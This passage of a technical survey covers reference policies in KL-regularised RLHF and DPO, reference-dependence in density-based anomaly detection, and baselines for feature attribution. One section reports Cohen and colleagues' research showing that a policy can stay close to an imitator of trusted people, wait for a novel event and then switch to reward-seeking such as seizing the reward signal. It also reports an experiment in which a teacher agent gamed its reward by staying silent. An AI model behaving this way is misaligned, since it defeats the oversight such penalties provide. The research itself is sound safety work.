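On the rival reading, the penalty only protects against errors in the reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this reason for it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes the penalty as keeping the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate, but adds that it preserves variety. If accuracy were the only concern, a perfect reward would make the penalty unnecessary, and the policy could always give the best response.

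Defenders of the rival view can object that the reward should account for variety. A user who wants ten different drafts can reward differences between drafts, and closeness to ordinary web text is an odd substitute. A Bayesian can reply that some models are supposed to represent a distribution. For example, a model that predicts what patients will ask a doctor should not always predict the most likely question. I find the Bayesian reading more natural for a predictor and the rival reading more natural for an assistant that has to choose an action.

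The two readings can support different references. Suppose people have rated answers from a casual chat model, and the developers also have a model trained on answers by experts. If the expert answers better represent what the developers want before considering the reward, the Bayesian reading favours the expert model. The rival reading favours the chat model, because the reward model was trained only on responses of that kind. Rafailov and colleagues faced a related problem with public datasets whose source model was unavailable, so they trained a substitute reference on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch with the source model. Developers often avoid the conflict by using the same instruction-tuned model to produce the rated responses and to serve as the reference.

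*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the rival reading some formal support. It assumes that people compare responses drawn from the reference, that rewards are bounded, and that the developers choose from a finite set of reward functions. Under these assumptions, the learned policy's shortfall on the regularised objective is, with high probability, at most a constant times *C*/*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons. *C* is the largest factor by which any policy within a certain KL divergence of the reference can raise the probability of a response. The guarantee is weak when nearby policies favour responses that the reference seldom produces, because people will have compared few of them.

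The readings also differ on whether the reference should move during training. Zhang uses the policy that generated the current training data as the reference, which removes the need for a separate fixed model. If each round reached its exact optimum with the same reward, and the resulting policy became the next reference, *n* rounds would have the same result as one round with β divided by *n*. In the example, five rounds would take the better response from 0.1 percent to 96 percent. On the Bayesian reading, this counts the same evidence five times. On the rival reading, it is reasonable if developers collect new ratings along the way to keep the reward model accurate on the responses the policy now produces.

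### The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, turns the formula for the optimal policy around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

*r*(*y*) = β log [π*(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)] + β log *Z*.

Rafailov and colleagues combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choice. It assumes that people prefer response *y*₁ to *y*₂ with probability σ(*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Only the difference between the rewards matters, and *Z* is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. The developers can therefore train the policy directly on people's choices, with

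β log [π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)]

in place of the reward. This is the policy's implicit reward. For each pair, training minimises −log σ(implicit reward of the preferred response − implicit reward of the other).

In the first row of the table, the better response rises from 50 to 88 percent, which gives it an implicit reward of 0.28, and the worse response falls from 50 to 12 percent, which gives it −0.72. The difference is 1, as it should be, and it is also 1 in the other two rows. For a difference of 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people choose the better response 73 percent of the time. If people do choose it that often, policies that give it a probability of 88, 45 or 0.7 percent all fit the data equally well, each with its own reference. More comparisons of these two responses would not help to choose among the policies.

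Two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, because they then predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions and for any given reference, each class of equivalent rewards includes some policy's implicit reward. The reference therefore does not restrict which preferences DPO can learn, but it affects how often the resulting model gives the preferred responses.

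The implicit reward can have the opposite sign from the policy's own preference. For example, if the reference gives a response 99 percent probability and the policy gives it 88 percent, the implicit reward difference is −1.3, against that response. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and tested it on new pairs. With β at 0.1, the implicit reward was higher for the preferred response in 72 percent of pairs, but the policy gave that response the higher probability in only about half.

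### Training without a reference

Some methods drop π_ref from the implicit reward and use β log π(*y*). This is equivalent to using a uniform reference, which gives each of *N* possible responses probability 1/*N*. The uniform reference adds the constant β log *N* to every implicit reward, and this constant cancels when we compare two responses.

The same equivalence holds in the original objective. The entropy of a policy, *H*(π) = −Σ π(*y*) log π(*y*), measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The KL divergence from a uniform reference is log *N* − *H*(π), so the objective becomes

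average reward + β *H*(π) − β log *N*.

When the reference is uniform, its term in the objective is constant, so the objective reduces to that of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which also rewards a policy for spreading probability over many outputs. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(*r*(*y*)/β). Liu, Liu and Cohan prove that DPO without a reference has this objective, and *Advantage Matching* (2026) also lists maximum-entropy learning as the special case with a uniform reference.

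A uniform reference is a strange prior for language because it makes gibberish as likely as sense. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ sequences of ten tokens. If one of them has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the optimal policy with β = 0.5 gives the rewarded sequence a probability of about 7 in 10⁴⁵. β would have to fall to about 0.01 for that probability to reach one half. The reference also depends on how developers tokenise text and limit response length, since there are 32,000 times as many sequences of eleven tokens as of ten.

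Models trained without a reference usually write sensible text because they start from a model that already does. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) found that its reference-free method kept the KL divergence from the starting model low without a penalty. The paper attributes this to small training steps, varied data and the tendency of language models to retain what they know.

SimPO also changes the implicit reward by dividing it by the number of tokens in the response, |*y*|:

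(β/|*y*|) log π(*y*).

If the total log-probability isn't divided by the number of tokens, longer responses are at a disadvantage because every token lowers the total. For example, if each token has a probability of 0.5, the total is −6.9 for ten tokens and −13.9 for twenty, while the average is −0.69 for both. When people prefer the longer response, training on totals has to inflate its probability to make up the difference. Meng and colleagues found that removing the division led to longer, worse responses.

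Dividing by length means that SimPO no longer matches maximum-entropy training with a uniform reference. Setting the reward equal to the new expression plus a constant *c* for the prompt, and solving for the policy, gives

π(*y*) = exp(|*y*| (*r*(*y*) − *c*) / β),

where *c* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward now counts once per token. With β at 2, a reward difference of 0.1 gives odds of 1.6 to 1 between two ten-token responses and 148 to 1 between two hundred-token responses. In ordinary maximum-entropy training, the odds would be 1.05 to 1 in both cases.

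SimPO also requires the preferred response to beat the rejected one by a margin γ. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) interprets this margin as a hidden reference policy. Subtracting γ has the same effect as using a reference whose average log-probability per token is γ/β higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one in every training pair. Such a reference would already agree with every human label. With β at 2 and γ at 1, it would make a typical token of the preferred response about 1.65 times as likely as a typical token of the rejected one.

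This reference is hypothetical, and for some datasets it cannot exist. If people prefer *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *A* to *C*, the gap between *A* and *C* would have to equal both γ/β and 2γ/β. The interpretation works when each prompt has a single pair, as in the data Zhao and colleagues used.

Besides reference-free training, Liu, Liu and Cohan consider replacing the starting model with a reference *p*(*y*), the probability of a response when the model has not seen the prompt. The implicit reward is then β log [π(*y*|*x*) / *p*(*y*)], which is high when the prompt makes the response much more likely. A stock phrase that could follow any prompt gets little reward.

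### Several reference policies

Developers may want to keep a model close to several others, such as one that is good at medicine and one that is careful about safety. They can give reference π_*i* a weight α_*i*, with the weights adding up to 1, and subtract β Σ α_*i* KL(π ‖ π_*i*) from the average reward. The logarithms combine:

Σ α_*i* KL(π ‖ π_*i*) = Σ π(*y*) log [π(*y*) / Π π_*i*(*y*)^α_*i*].

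The weighted average of the divergences KL(π ‖ π_*i*) from several reference policies equals, up to a constant, the divergence from a single reference proportional to their weighted geometric mean. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves that the optimal policy is proportional to that mean times exp(*r*(*y*)/β). The paper also covers the reversed divergence, KL(π_*i* ‖ π), for which the combined reference is the ordinary weighted average and the solution has a different form.

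The order makes a large difference when the references disagree. Suppose that two equally weighted references give the better response probabilities of 50 percent and 0.1 percent. With the same rewards and β as before, the better response ends up with a probability of 19 percent under the usual order and 68 percent under the opposite order. An earlier approximation for the usual order, based on a harmonic mean, would give only 2 percent.

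With the KL divergence in its usual order, a response gets zero probability if any one of the references gives it zero probability. An ordinary average of the references gives a response some probability if any of them does. Developers who want to combine the abilities of several models may prefer the average, but those who include a reference because it never does something harmful will want the usual order.

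### Closeness to an imitation of a trusted policy

A reference policy can only prevent harmful behaviour if it gives that behaviour little or no probability. Developers may trust certain people to avoid a bad outcome, but they have to use a model trained to imitate those people as the reference. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a policy can be close to such a model without being close to the people's own behaviour, even when the imitation is excellent.

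KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a trained policy can be far from a trusted policy even when both are close to an imitation of the trusted policy. This could not happen with an ordinary distance. Suppose each policy is a coin. The trusted coin never lands heads, while the imitation and the trained coin both land heads 1 percent of the time. The divergence of the trained coin from the imitation is zero, and that of the trusted coin from the imitation is about 0.01. But the divergence of the trained coin from the trusted coin is infinite, because the trained coin sometimes lands heads and the trusted coin never does.

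Imitation training makes KL(trusted ‖ imitation) small, which mainly prevents the imitation from ruling out things that people do and is much less effective at making it rule out things that people never do. If the imitation gives a harmful action a probability of 1 in 1,000, a policy that always takes that action has a KL divergence from the imitation of only log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

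The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction to predict the actions of trusted people. This method includes every computable way of predicting a sequence, each expressed as a program. A program of length ℓ bits starts with weight 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs start with more weight. The imitator then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the trusted people.

Suppose that an event *E* happens for the first time. By the theorem, some policy achieves nearly the maximum reward from then on, while its total divergence from the imitator is at most about Δ log 2 nats. Δ is the number of bits needed to describe the reward function, the event and a target level of reward, plus a constant. The target is described through its product with the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the length of this description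 is harder to interpret. The published statement divides Δ by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound than the proof supports.

The proof pairs every program that predicts the people with a modified copy. The copy makes the same predictions until *E* happens and then predicts that the people will pursue near-maximal reward. It is at most Δ bits longer than the original, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. Since *E* has never happened, the two have made identical predictions, and the observations have not changed the ratio of their weights. When *E* happens, the imitator therefore assigns the reward-seeking policy at least 2^−Δ of its total probability. If Δ were 20 bits, that would be about one in a million, and switching to reward-seeking would add at most 14 nats of KL divergence.

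The bound does not depend on how the trusted people behave or how long the policy continues afterwards. A policy can imitate the people without adding any KL divergence, wait for a new event and then switch. If developers use a penalty instead of a fixed limit, the switch incurs a one-time penalty of at most βΔ log 2, while the extra reward can accumulate for as long as the policy runs.

More training data helps very little. It makes some events familiar, so the next unprecedented event may take longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Even reaching a time step with a short description, such as step one trillion, is a new event.

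The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists close to the imitator, but not that training would find that policy or that the policy would be harmful. To reach those conclusions, Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent is capable enough to find such strategies and that near-maximal reward requires something dangerous, such as taking control of the reward signal. Solomonoff induction also cannot be computed exactly, and no one has shown that neural networks give similar weight to simple but unobserved behaviour. The constant in Δ might be small, as Cohen and colleagues expect, but the theorem does not give its value for a real model.

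An experiment tested whether a real language model, used as the reference policy, allows simple, unhuman behaviour. An agent was trained to play a teacher in a conversation with a student. Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, played the student and also served as the teacher's reference policy. The teacher's reward was a separate model's score of how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation had 256 tokens, and the teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

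With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so further silence added little divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, silence stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A low average divergence per token can therefore hide a large change in behaviour, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to look at the total divergence.

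In paired comparisons, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the untrained model's conversations over the 10-nat teacher's 85 percent of the time and over the 20-nat teacher's 89 percent of the time. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make an event happen reliably if its probability under the reference is about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from people than from the model that imitates them, but this is a guess about the data.

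The experiment supports the claim that simple behaviour can have a small KL divergence from a predictive model. Cohen and colleagues point out that it does not test whether behaviour with near-maximal reward usually has a simple description, because silence is simple for unrelated reasons. The experiment is also small. They kept three runs at each KL budget and discarded a fourth run at 10 nats, in which the agent had not learned to earn much reward.

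They do not recommend replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. A limit of 0.01 on that distance would let a policy take a catastrophic action 1 percent of the time even if a perfect reference never took it, whereas a finite KL divergence rules that out.

They propose changing the reference to a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible predictors of what the trusted people would do, and gives each action the lowest probability that any predictor assigns to it. Suppose one predictor gives heads 0 percent and tails 100 percent, while another gives heads 1 percent and tails 99 percent. The pessimistic imitator gives heads 0 percent and tails 99 percent, and asks a person for help with the remaining 1 percent probability.

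If the set contains the true trusted policy, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do. Lowering a reference's probabilities can only increase the divergence from it, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the trusted people. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true policy at all times if that policy had some weight at the start and the threshold for dropping predictors is low enough. Requests for help become rare, because the sum over time of the cube of their probability is finite.

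No one yet knows a practical way to approximate this imitator well, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. An ensemble of models might serve as the predictors, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility. A policy that stays this close to human behaviour might also lack some of the abilities it would need to outperform people.

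## What is proved about references in anomaly detection

The obvious reference in anomaly detection is the normal data, but many detectors also depend on a second reference, the scale or coordinates used to record the data. The main results about this second reference assume that the detector uses the exact distribution of normal data, so collecting more data would not change them.

### Density thresholding and the typicality test

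A probability density *p*(*x*) is probability per unit of length, or per unit of volume if *x* has several coordinates. Density thresholding flags every input with *p*(*x*) ≤ λ. The threshold λ is chosen so that a fixed share of normal data passes.

When data have many coordinates, the point of highest density can be unlike a typical sample. Suppose an input has *d* independent coordinates, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest at the origin, but nearly all samples lie about √*d* away, because their squared coordinates add up to about *d*. If *d* is 3,072, the number of values in a small colour image, that distance is about 55.

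Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that this effect explains a known failure. Models trained on photographs of things like frogs, ships and trucks gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to their own training images, yet they never generated anything resembling a house number. The researchers proposed a typicality test, which can also flag inputs whose density is too high. A batch of *M* inputs passes if

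| (1/*M*) Σ −log *p*(*x*ₘ) − *H* | ≤ ε,

where *H* is the entropy, the average of −log *p* over normal data. They set ε by resampling normal data that they had kept out of training. For a single input in the bell-curve example, the condition becomes ½ |*d* − ‖*x*‖²| ≤ ε, where ‖*x*‖ is the distance from the origin. The test accepts a thin shell around the origin and rejects the origin itself.

Whether the origin is anomalous depends on how we group the points. *The hidden assumptions and pitfalls of density based anomaly detection* (Abu Zaid, 2022) points out that a small ball at the origin contains more probability than any region of equal volume in the shell. The shell contains most of the samples only because it is much larger. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the origin looks perfectly typical if we judge points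 by the average of their coordinates instead of their distance from the origin. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 is at a typical distance, √*d*, but when *d* = 3,072 its average is about 55 standard deviations from the mean.

### Measuring the same data differently

Suppose someone relabels the data by replacing each *x* with *z* = *f*(*x*), where *f* is continuous and invertible, so no information is lost. The change-of-variables formula gives the new density:

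*p*_Z(*f*(*x*)) = *p*_X(*x*) / |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|.

The denominator is the factor by which *f* stretches volume near *x*. In one dimension, it is the slope |*f*′(*x*)|. Stretching a region spreads the same probability over more space, which lowers the density.

For example, suppose a factory's normal pipes have radii *x* between 0 and 1 centimetre, with density 2*x*. The density is 0.2 at *x* = 0.1 and 1.8 at *x* = 0.9, so narrow pipes are rarer. A second engineer records the cross-section, which is proportional to *z* = *x*². The slope of *x*² is 2*x*, and dividing by it gives a density of 2*x*/(2*x*) = 1 for every pipe. A third engineer records the water flow through each pipe at a fixed pressure, which for smooth flow is proportional to *z* = *x*⁴. The density is now 2*x*/(4*x*³) = 1/(2*x*²), which is 50 for the narrow pipe and about 0.62 for the wide one.

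If each engineer flags the 5 percent of pipes with the lowest density, the first flags pipes narrower than 0.22 centimetres and the third flags pipes wider than 0.97 centimetres. The second has no basis for flagging any pipe. All three have a perfect density model of the same pipes and agree on the probability of any set of pipes.

The typicality test does somewhat better here. Applied to one pipe at a time, it flags the same narrow pipes whether the engineer records radius or flow. But if the engineer records cross-sections, every pipe has the same log-density, so the test flags none of them.

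Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, explain that a linear relabelling preserves the ranking because it multiplies every density by the same factor. Converting centimetres to inches is linear, and so is the common step of subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Taking logarithms is not linear and can change the ranking.

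### Making any point normal or anomalous

Le Lan and Dinh's first construction relabels points so that all are equally normal. It replaces the first coordinate with its percentile, then each later coordinate with its percentile among cases that share the earlier coordinates. The result has density 1 everywhere, so neither density thresholding nor the typicality test can distinguish between points. For the pipes, this construction gives *x*², the cross-section.

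The second construction imposes any chosen ranking. It starts with a continuous score *s*(*x*) that never falls below some positive number. It leaves all coordinates but the last unchanged and stretches the last one at the rate *p*(*x*)/*s*(*x*). By the change-of-variables formula, the new density is *p*(*x*) divided by that rate, so it equals *s*(*x*). For the pipes, *s* = 1/(2*x*²) makes the rate 4*x*³, which gives the flow. If *s* is 0.1 in some small region of normal data and 1 elsewhere, density thresholding and the one-input typicality test both flag that region as anomalous. Le Lan and Dinh warn that someone could manipulate a detector in this way without changing its model.

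Always converting the data to a standard distribution, such as a bell curve, does not prevent this. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, with two or more coordinates, for any normal point and any anomalous one, some relabelling swaps the two and leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

Nobody is likely to record data in such contrived coordinates by accident, but ordinary coordinates can also give odd results. Le Lan and Dinh generated an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them black. About one in a thousand was white, and one in ten thousand was a particular dark grey. The black pixels were spread across a region of colour space a thousand times as large as the white pixels' region, so the two had equal densities, and both methods would flag only the grey. Most people would pick out the white pixels, even though the grey ones were rarer.

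These proofs assume that the density of normal data is positive everywhere. Some researchers object that house numbers never occur among photographs of frogs and ships, so a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero. On this view, the failures come from imperfect models. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even a little random noise in the images makes every image possible. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, accept that poor models may be part of the explanation.

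### Comparing with a background distribution

A likelihood ratio does not depend on the coordinates. It divides the normal density *p*(*x*) by a second density *q*(*x*), called the background, and flags inputs for which *p*/*q* is low. Changing coordinates divides both densities by the same stretching factor, which cancels in the ratio. The table uses a background in which all radii are equally likely.

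| Quantity recorded | Normal density at *x* = 0.1 and 0.9 | Background density at *x* = 0.1 and 0.9 | Ratio at *x* = 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0.2 and 1.8 | 1 and 1 | 0.2 and 1.8 |
| Cross-section | 1 and 1 | 5 and 0.56 | 0.2 and 1.8 |
| Flow | 50 and 0.62 | 250 and 0.34 | 0.2 and 1.8 |

Kasieczka and colleagues tested how relabelling the coordinates of data affects trained detectors. Their normal data had two bell-curve coordinates with mean 0, and the anomalies had mean 1. An autoencoder, which flags inputs that it cannot compress and reconstruct well, detected the anomalies reasonably well, and so did a density model. Replacing each coordinate with its percentile made both fail. After another relabelling, both systematically rated the anomalies as more normal than the normal data. A classifier trained to tell normal data from a mixture with 10 percent anomalies performed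 equally well in all three cases, because it estimates a likelihood ratio, which relabelling does not change. In simulated particle collisions with realistic measurements, relabelling had a smaller but not negligible effect.

The ratio still depends on the background. If the background makes all flows equally likely instead of all radii, the ratios are 50 and 0.62, and the wide pipe becomes the suspicious one. But users of a ratio have to state their background and can't leave the choice to whoever recorded the data, as users of a density can.

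### When density thresholding is the best test

Suppose normal data has distribution *p* and anomalies have a known distribution *q*. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, among tests that flag the same share of normal data, the one that flags the inputs with the highest *q*/*p* catches the most anomalies. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) applies this to density thresholding, which flags the inputs with the lowest *p*. If the anomalies are uniform, *q* is constant, so these inputs also have the highest *q*/*p* and density thresholding is the best test.

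Density thresholding can also be the best test for a particular distribution of normal data when the anomalies are not uniform. This happens exactly when *q*/*p* depends only on the value of *p* and falls as *p* rises, as it does for faulty pipes with density 2(1 − *x*). Only uniform anomalies make density thresholding the best test for every possible distribution of normal data, because any two points have equal density under some such distribution, and *q* must then be equal at those points.

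Uniform anomalies in one set of coordinates are usually not uniform in another. The two rules below each flag 5 percent of normal pipes.

| Faulty pipes are uniform in | Caught by flagging the narrowest pipes | Caught by flagging the widest pipes |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 22% | 2.5% |
| Cross-section | 5% | 5% |
| Flow | 0.25% | 9.75% |

Choosing coordinates therefore means choosing a background without stating it. The density of *z* = *f*(*x*) is *p*(*x*)/|*f*′(*x*)|, which is a likelihood ratio with |*f*′(*x*)| as the background. This background is 1 for radius, 2*x* for cross-section and 4*x*³ for flow. Le Lan and Dinh make the same point using measure theory, where every density is defined relative to a measure of volume, and changing coordinates changes that measure.

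Conversely, Järve and colleagues suspect that some relabelling can always make the anomalies uniformly distributed. The percentile construction provides such a relabelling if the anomalies have a positive density throughout a convex region. In the new coordinates, the normal density equals the original *p*/*q*, so density thresholding becomes the likelihood-ratio test. But finding these coordinates requires knowing *q*, which developers usually don't know.

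Density thresholding can fail badly when anomalies are concentrated. *FLatS* (Lin and Gu, 2023) gives an example in which normal data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anomalies have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1. The value 0 has the highest density under the normal data, but its density under the anomalies is ten times as high. Li and colleagues give a case in which a worse density model detects anomalies better. The normal data have mean 0 and the anomalies have mean 2, both with variance 1. The best test flags only high values, while thresholding the true density flags both tails. A model that wrongly puts the mean of the normal data far below zero gives high values the lowest density, so it ranks the inputs correctly.

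### Should a verdict survive relabelling?

Le Lan and Dinh propose the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, no continuous invertible re-encoding of the inputs should change which ones a detector flags. They argue by analogy with classification. A photograph of a cat shows a cat whether the file stores raw pixels or a reversible encoding of them, and an ideal classifier could learn the right label from either. If being anomalous is also a property of the thing photographed, the encoding should not affect whether a detector flags it.

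According to Abu Zaid, reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rejected the paper mainly because they disagreed with this principle. Critics can argue that a representation legitimately encodes prior knowledge. An engineer who records flow because blockages and leaks affect it has provided useful information, which a detector that ignored the choice of representation would waste.

Abu Zaid adds that a detector cannot both satisfy the principle and learn what is anomalous from normal data alone. In his example, particles have states spread evenly between 0 and 1, except for one interval where the density is half as high. Scientists want to find this interval but can only measure which of two particles has the higher state. By comparing one particle with many others, they learn its percentile. Percentiles are uniformly distributed wherever the interval lies, so the scientists cannot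 locate it from these comparisons. An invariant detector must treat the original states and the percentiles alike, so it cannot find the interval even when given the original states. For data with one coordinate, such a detector can only flag percentiles that its designers fixed in advance.

With more coordinates, Le Lan and Dinh's exchange of two points leads to the even stronger conclusion that a detector that learns only from the distribution of normal data can satisfy the principle only by flagging everything or nothing. The exchange leaves that distribution unchanged, so the detector must flag the same region before and after. But the principle requires the flags to move with the points, whichever two are exchanged.

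The principle is therefore too strong for detectors that learn only from normal data. But the critics' defence works only if someone chose the representation with the anomalies in mind. Camera settings, image processing and downsampling all affect a photograph's density, and people usually choose them for other purposes. Removing irrelevant information is not enough either, because stretching each remaining coordinate could still change the ranking.

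Le Lan and Dinh recommend making the prior knowledge explicit, for example as a background distribution. Abu Zaid agrees that a background makes the definition of an anomaly consistent across representations, but doubts that developers can always specify a good one. He notes that users of density thresholding usually justify it by assuming that anomalies are rare, overlap little with normal data and are not too concentrated. The last assumption is about distances, so it also depends on the coordinates. Neither side holds that normal data alone determine what is anomalous.

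### Text and network activations

Text is discrete, so each string has a probability instead of a density, and renaming the strings does not change it. The constructions above therefore do not apply directly. But flagging the least probable strings still involves a reference, which is the uniform distribution over strings of the permitted length. This test is the best one if anomalies follow that distribution. Like a uniform reference policy in training, the distribution gives a string of gibberish the same probability as a meaningful string.

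The probabilities also depend on what counts as the same item. If half of writers use "colour" and half use "color", each spelling has half the probability of the word. Le Lan and Dinh mention tokenisation and the choice of language as similar decisions. Li and colleagues imagine normal data covering 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common and a model learns the frequency of each breed, a typical dog seems 100 times as anomalous as a typical cat. Someone who only wants to detect other animals should count all dogs as one category and all cats as another.

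Repetitive text can also look too normal. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that when anomalies come from a distribution *Q*, their average log-probability under a perfect model *P* of normal data is

−KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) − *H*(*Q*).

Anomalies with low entropy *H*(*Q*) can therefore score higher than normal data. Suppose a normal sequence consists of 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. Any particular sequence with 90 heads has a log-probability of −32.5, while the sequence with 100 heads has −10.5, even though it occurs only about once in 38,000 sequences.

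When a likelihood ratio compares a model *P* with a background *R*, the entropy of the data distribution *Q* cancels, and the average log-ratio is KL(*Q* ‖ *R*) − KL(*Q* ‖ *P*). But the background still has to suit the anomaly. Suppose the model is a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, flipped 100 times. With a fair coin as the background, the log-ratio is 58.8 for 100 heads and 36.8 for 90 heads, so the test still ranks the 100 heads as more normal. With a background coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time, the log-ratios are −9.5 and 14.4, and the test ranks the 100 heads as more anomalous.

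Many detectors work on a network's activations instead of its inputs. One common kind measures the Mahalanobis distance from an activation to the nearest class average, which accounts for how much normal activations vary in each direction. Another measures the distance to the nearest normal examples. Lin and Gu argue that both kinds essentially estimate the density of normal activations, and so assume that anomalies are uniformly distributed in activation space. They recommend a likelihood ratio and use Wikipedia text as the background distribution.

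These coordinates come from the network's training and are partly accidental. In many networks, we can multiply one activation by 10 and divide the weights applied to it by 10 without changing any output. The Mahalanobis distance stays the same because it adjusts for the spread of the data, but the nearest normal example may change. A detector that relies on the nearest normal example can therefore give different results for two networks that behave identically.

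Activations can also lose information about the input, and no choice of reference distribution can recover it. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether pictures of dogs could be detected as new from its activations. The network had not needed to learn what separates dogs from cats, so the activations for the two overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs little better than chance.

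## Attributions recomputed, and manipulated, with other baselines

Baseline attribution methods take the difference between a model's output on an input and its output on a baseline, and divide it among the input's features. Changing the baseline therefore usually changes the attributions. Researchers have measured how much they change by keeping the model and the input fixed and replacing only the baseline, but these comparisons can't show which baseline is right.

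### Baselines for photographs

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) applied Integrated Gradients to Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It compared attribution maps from different baselines on four photographs and found that every baseline had a drawback.

| Baseline | Drawback |
|---|---|
| One solid colour | Pixels of that colour get no credit, so a black baseline makes the black parts of a killer whale look unimportant |
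| The valid image furthest from the photograph | It contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it does not represent absence |
| A blurred copy | Pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change, and may get little credit |
| Random noise | Some pixels land near their original values by chance and lose credit, unless the user averages over many noise images |
| Other training images, averaged | The calculation needs more samples to settle |

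The first drawback also affects other kinds of data. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of zero it receives no attribution for a patient's predicted risk.

The maps show absolute values, so readers cannot tell positive contributions from negative ones. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless credit this work with showing that a zero baseline and a mean baseline can disagree on the sign of most features. The work has no mean baseline and does not count signs, so it does not support that claim.

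Sturmfels and colleagues also tried to rank the baselines with a deletion test. For 1,000 correctly classified images, they replaced the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how quickly the score for the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as those two when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. The researchers did not name a best baseline.

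### Tests that need a baseline of their own

A deletion test has to replace the deleted pixels with something, so it too requires choosing a baseline. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the test on more than 15 attribution methods, using one network and over 2,000 photographs. When they changed the replacement values, the ranking of the methods changed substantially.

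The same thing happens in linear models. For the model *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ at the input (10, 2), setting *x*₁ to zero lowers the output by 10 and setting *x*₂ to zero lowers it by 6, so *x*₁ seems more important. But adding random noise between 0 and 1 to *x*₁ changes the output by 0.5 on average, while adding it to *x*₂ changes the output by 1.5, so *x*₂ seems more important. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, Integrated Gradients is among the best methods if the test sets inputs to zero, while methods based on the gradient alone are best if it adds noise.

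They also ran an insertion test, which starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but 80 percent of the score came from images unlike those the network was trained on, so methods may score well mainly by quickly making the image look ordinary again.

Picard and colleagues argue that a good baseline should remove information without making the image look abnormal to the network. None of the existing baselines they tested did both. They built a new one by adjusting an image until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer were zero, and it balanced the two goals better than the existing baselines did.

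### How far the scores move

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three methods on 500 photographs and one network. The table gives their scores on DiffID, which combines insertion and deletion tests; higher scores are better. Guided and Spectral Integrated Gradients replace the straight line between baseline and input with other paths.

| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
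|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The score of ordinary Integrated Gradients nearly doubles from the zero baseline to the blurred one. Guided Integrated Gradients ranks first, second or third, depending on the baseline. Anyone who compared the methods with a single baseline could therefore reach a conclusion that another baseline would reverse.

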